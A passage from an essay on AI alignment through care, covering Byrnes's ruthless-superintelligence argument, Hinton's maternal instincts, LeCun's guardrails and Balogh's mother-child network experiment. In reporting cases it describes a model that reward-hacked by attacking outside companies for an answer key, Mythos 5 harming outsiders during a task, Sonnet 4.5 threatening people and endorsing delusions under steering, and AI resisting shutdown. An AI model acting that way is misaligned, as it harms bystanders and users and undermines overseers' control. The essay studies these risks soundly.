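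So an AI could perhaps treat people well without sharing their feelings. But the human evidence can't settle this, because people with little empathy have other reasons to behave. They need friends and employers, they fear prison, and they were taught rules growing up. A sufficiently powerful AI might need nobody's cooperation and have nothing to fear. Bloom's rational compassion, unlike indifference, also requires that other people's welfare matter to the reasoner.

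### Machines that search and machines that imitate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers will end up building AI systems that are indifferent to everyone's welfare. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that is useful. His argument has five steps.

1. An AI that starts successful companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
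2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system searches for actions that lead to a desired outcome, or it has learned to imitate skilled people.
3. Search leads to ruthlessness unless designers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to prevent it.
4. Imitators are not ruthless by default, because most of the people they imitate aren't.
5. Imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will require search.

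The first step seems right. The division into two kinds of system is weaker, because today's language models learn first from human writing and then from reinforcement learning. Byrnes believes that nearly all their ability still comes from imitating human writing. A commenter on the essay objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. The models' success on very hard mathematics problems also makes them look less like mere imitators, but those problems belong to existing fields, and Byrnes is talking about inventing new fields without human help.

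Byrnes supports the third step with the experience of people who built reinforcement-learning agents before language models became dominant. Those agents, like the boat in CoastRunners, found loopholes in whatever objective they had. He says that search turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to maximise the probability of happiness, perhaps by forcibly drugging the human, and turns a rule against lying into a rule against getting caught. Anthropic's experimental model fits this description well. After training on tasks that were open to cheating, it attacked outside companies to get an answer key.

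But people also search for ways to reach their goals, and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and attributes it to evolved social instincts, so this step in his argument depends entirely on his claim that nobody knows how to build an equivalent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, the method he distrusts, to train a model for good character, which is some evidence that developers have started to learn how. He could answer that the model had already picked up a lot of human decency by imitation before that training.

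However, human writing is full of cruel people as well as kind ones, which is probably where GPT-4o got its "toxic persona". Byrnes is probably right that an AI that imitates people will not be ruthless *by default*, but it could become ruthless by imitating the cruel ones.

Most of the disagreement in the comments is about the last step. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have invented whole new fields of science, as humanity did. He doubts they could. To do it, they would have to keep changing their own parameters, and they would need some way to select which new ideas to learn. He argues that this selection method would amount to an objective, and that centuries of training on it would erase any kindness the models had learned from people.

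A commenter who is more hopeful about language models replies that developers could keep training the model's character alongside everything else. The commenter points out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that this often strengthens those values. The commenter thinks AI systems of roughly human ability are more than 50% likely to keep a decent character this way, but is more nervous about superintelligence.

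A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose a good character starts at full strength, and each round of learning wears away 1% of what remains. After 100 rounds 37% is left, and after 500 rounds less than 1%. If each round also includes character training that restores a tenth of the total loss so far, the character settles at about 92% of its original strength. If the training restores only a thousandth, it settles at about 9%.

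So dilution isn't inevitable in the way Byrnes's picture suggests, but preserving a model's character takes work. It also depends on whether developers can tell how much of that character has been lost. Character training that improved only what a model says would look successful in this calculation while the character behind its actions kept fading. Byrnes's conclusion seems too strong as a prediction, but it is a good warning against assuming that today's fairly decent models will stay decent through any amount of further training.

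### A mother controlled by her baby

Hinton also thinks developers need to build something like a social instinct into AI. In Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI agents would quickly adopt two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued that trying to keep such systems permanently submissive won't work. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts" towards people.

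Hinton expects most AI mothers to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die. Bostrom made the same point in 2003 about a true friend, who wants to keep caring about you. The argument is reasonable for a system that already cares about people above all else, but it doesn't help anyone build one, and a system with a small error in what it cares about would preserve that error for the same reason. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that Hinton later questioned, in October 2026, whether a protective disposition could survive in a system able to rewrite its own code.

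The comparison is also a weaker model of how people could control AI than it looks. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats and where it lives, and she overrules it for its own good. Hinton seems to accept something like this for AI. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because "that's the way to get stuff done". An AI with good maternal instincts might keep people safe but leave them few important decisions.

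Hinton's proposal describes a result more than a method. He says that present systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and that "we have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether anyone had begun work on this, he answered "Not really". The nearest existing technique is probably the kind of character training OpenAI tried.

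Checking that the care was real would be harder than training it. Asking the model is little use, because models can already produce answers that sound caring. A better test would keep the task the same and change only what happens to a person, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it gave Mythos 5 increasingly strong evidence that the maintainer was real. A model that cared should back off as that evidence grows. The test fails if the model recognises it as a test, and passing it in a few hundred scenarios would not show what a much more capable successor would do.

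The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. TechCentral.ie, which endorses his criticism, adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, which gives no guarantee once incentives change. Maternal behaviour does have an intricate biology. In rats, pregnancy hormones make the mother's brain sensitive to other hormones that help trigger nursing and the defence of her pups.

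Thagard is right that no computer has this machinery, but safety depends on whether an AI reliably acts as if people matter, which might not require hormones. Sonnet 4.5 has no hormones, but turning its "calm" pattern up or down changed whether it threatened anyone. Thagard's objection is stronger against the word "instinct". Evolution tested maternal care over millions of years in animals that had young to raise. Developers can't copy the result, so they would have to build something new and test how it behaves under pressure.

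Real maternal instincts are not always worth copying, either. A rat mother will often look after any pup she meets, but a ewe bonds with her own lamb and rejects others. An AI with a ewe's instincts towards its user could be dangerous to everyone else. Mythos 5 hurt outsiders while doing a job that people had given it, and a stronger attachment to those people would not obviously have helped.

### LeCun's built-in guardrails

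LeCun regards Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own idea, "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as wanting to hardwire AI systems so they can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. Many simple rules would come under them. The Decoder reports LeCun's example that a robot must not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

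LeCun's design is more specific than Hinton's proposal about where the care would be. Engineers write an *intrinsic cost* into the system, and the system looks for actions that will keep this cost low over the long run. To motivate empathy, the machine would feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans, according to a passage from LeCun's paper quoted in Byrnes's critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

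Engineers could check the simple rules fairly easily by putting a robot in a kitchen and watching its arm. The empathy term is much harder. The system has to *perceive* joy, so it depends on some learned detector of smiles or cheerful voices, which are only a proxy for joy. A system that searched hard for ways to satisfy the term might drug people, as Byrnes fears, or pay them to smile. It could also satisfy the term by avoiding hospitals, where fewer people are joyful and more need help.

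The two main guardrails can also conflict. If a user orders the machine to hurt somebody, submission favours obeying and empathy favours refusing, so the engineers have to decide which takes priority. LeCun can reply that they would at least make that decision openly and in advance. But his approach needs a different kind of system from today's language models, which have no separate place for engineers to write such a rule and be sure it governs the model's behaviour.

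### Giving a machine something to lose

Some neuroscientists think an AI needs something closer to feelings of its own. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in *Science Robotics* that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising and acting out emotions, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They want AI to be "artificially vulnerable" as well. Antonio Damasio, a co-author, told Crable that an empathic AI must behave as if harm and benefit to others "are occurring to itself". In his design, the machine tries to keep internal numbers representing its health or integrity within a safe range, and bad actions push them out of that range.

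Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested a very simple version. They based their simulation on experiments in which one capuchin monkey has food and another, behind a mesh, has none. Each of the two simulated agents has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and the simulation ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. Only one agent has food, and at each step it can eat or pass food to its partner.

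The agent with the food learns by reinforcement learning, earning a reward when its *drive*, a measure of unmet need, goes down. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent: one with only its own needs, one that could also see its partner's energy, one whose drive was its own need plus half of its partner's, and one that could see its partner's energy and also had the shared drive.

Agents that could see their partner's hunger but did not share it rarely passed any food, just like agents with no information about it. Agents with the shared drive kept themselves and their partner alive for long periods. When they could also see their partner's energy, they passed food more selectively, when the partner needed it. The same pattern appeared in more complicated worlds where the agents moved about.

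This result shows clearly that knowing about a need isn't a motive to meet it, but the formula practically guarantees it. If low energy counts as 1 and high energy as 0, an agent's shared drive when both agents are hungry is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Eating lowers the drive by 1 and sharing by only 0.5, so the agent feeds itself first. Once it has eaten, only sharing lowers the drive, so it feeds its partner. Without the shared term, passing food would never lower the drive, however clearly the agent saw that its partner was starving. To meet Hinton's demand that AI care about us more than about itself, the weight would have to be above 1 instead of ½, so that a hungry agent would feed its hungry partner first.

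The same formula casts doubt on Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim that vulnerability is *necessary*. If the agent had no needs of its own and its drive included only its partner's needs, it would still earn a reward for sharing, because that reward comes from its concern for the partner, and hunger would never distract it.

Damasio's design could be harmful because it would deliberately give machines something like a survival instinct, which LeCun and Zador were reassured to think machines lack. An AI that treated threats to its own integrity as bad might resist shutdown more strongly than one that did not. Some researchers also object that a conscious machine might suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of whether ethical AI needs to be conscious, cites a proposal to suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050 for this reason.

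Defining shared distress also requires deciding how to count a partner's need after the partner dies. If it counts as zero, killing a suffering person lowers the shared drive as effectively as helping them. Yoshida and Man avoided this problem by ending the simulation whenever either agent starved, which isn't possible in the real world. In a follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) had agents learn to infer a partner's inner state from its outward signs, based on how they would express the same state themselves. This requires the two to be physically alike to some degree, which a computer and a person are not.

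### A mother network and a child network

By November 2026 Balogh, at Semmelweis University in Hungary, had tried to build a small version of Hinton's idea. He makes the AI the child rather than the mother, arguing that it has to learn care before it can give any. He begins with a theorem about indifference. If a learner's reward and inputs don't depend on what happens to another person, relabelling harmless outcomes as harmful doesn't change what it learns. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own objective.

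In Balogh's simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, and the child network has two steps to serve them. The child also earns reward from a task of its own, which competes with serving people. Sometimes the water is poisoned. A fixed list scores the outcome for the person as 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoning. A mother network judges the child's proposed actions and intervenes before a harmful one takes place, while the child trains a separate part of itself to reproduce those judgements.

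These judgements take later consequences into account. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Giving it to the thirsty person scores 0. Continuing the child's own task hurts nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water at once scores 1. The child may not take any action that scores below 0.5 if a better one is available, so it must replace the water.

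This is a veto, and it solves the problem with Russell's coffee robot. A fixed penalty for harm fails when the reward for the harmful action is large enough, whereas a veto rules out that action whatever the reward. In an experiment that combined water with speech, networks protected this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, and they completed all 270 speech episodes without saying a harmful word. The care also persisted after the mother left and through further learning.

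The guarantee depends on demanding conditions, which Balogh states clearly. The child receives an exact description of each situation, drawn from only 27 possible roles, and Balogh wrote the list of harms by hand. The veto and the rules for updating the network must also remain protected. He has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto and those rules, which is the most important part of Hinton's proposal for a system that can rewrite itself. He also did not test a child more capable than its mother. The result is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to maternal instincts, and it shows that learned care can persist in a world small enough for someone to list every way of hurting a person.

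### Care that goes wrong

Outside such a world, developers could specify care wrongly, just as they could any other goal. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses one such failure, in which powerful AI spoils people until they become passive. It contrasts this with good caregiving, which helps others become able to care and live engaged lives themselves. It also points out that care is morally neutral. Members of a drug cartel care about their operation, and the work gives their lives direction, much as humanitarian work does for a doctor in Médecins Sans Frontières.

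A developer could try to measure good caregiving by how satisfied people say they are, but a flattering assistant would score well. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "loving" made it more willing to endorse a user's delusion. Measuring people's independence instead might reward an AI for withholding help from someone who badly needs it. Parents face the same difficulty, though they usually know the child for years and can see how things turn out.

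*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines an extreme case that puts people in the position of the AI. Ants have somehow made humans serve them. In one story, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they end up covering much of the land with anteater farms and releasing the animals right beside the ants in order to rush in and kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it, and this genuinely saddens the humans. The ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

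Tighter limits avoid this but create another problem. In another story, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise, such as turning a sick ant away from the nest. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans identify it and understand how to stop it. But the rules forbid an antifungal treatment because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse despite the humans' best efforts within the rules.
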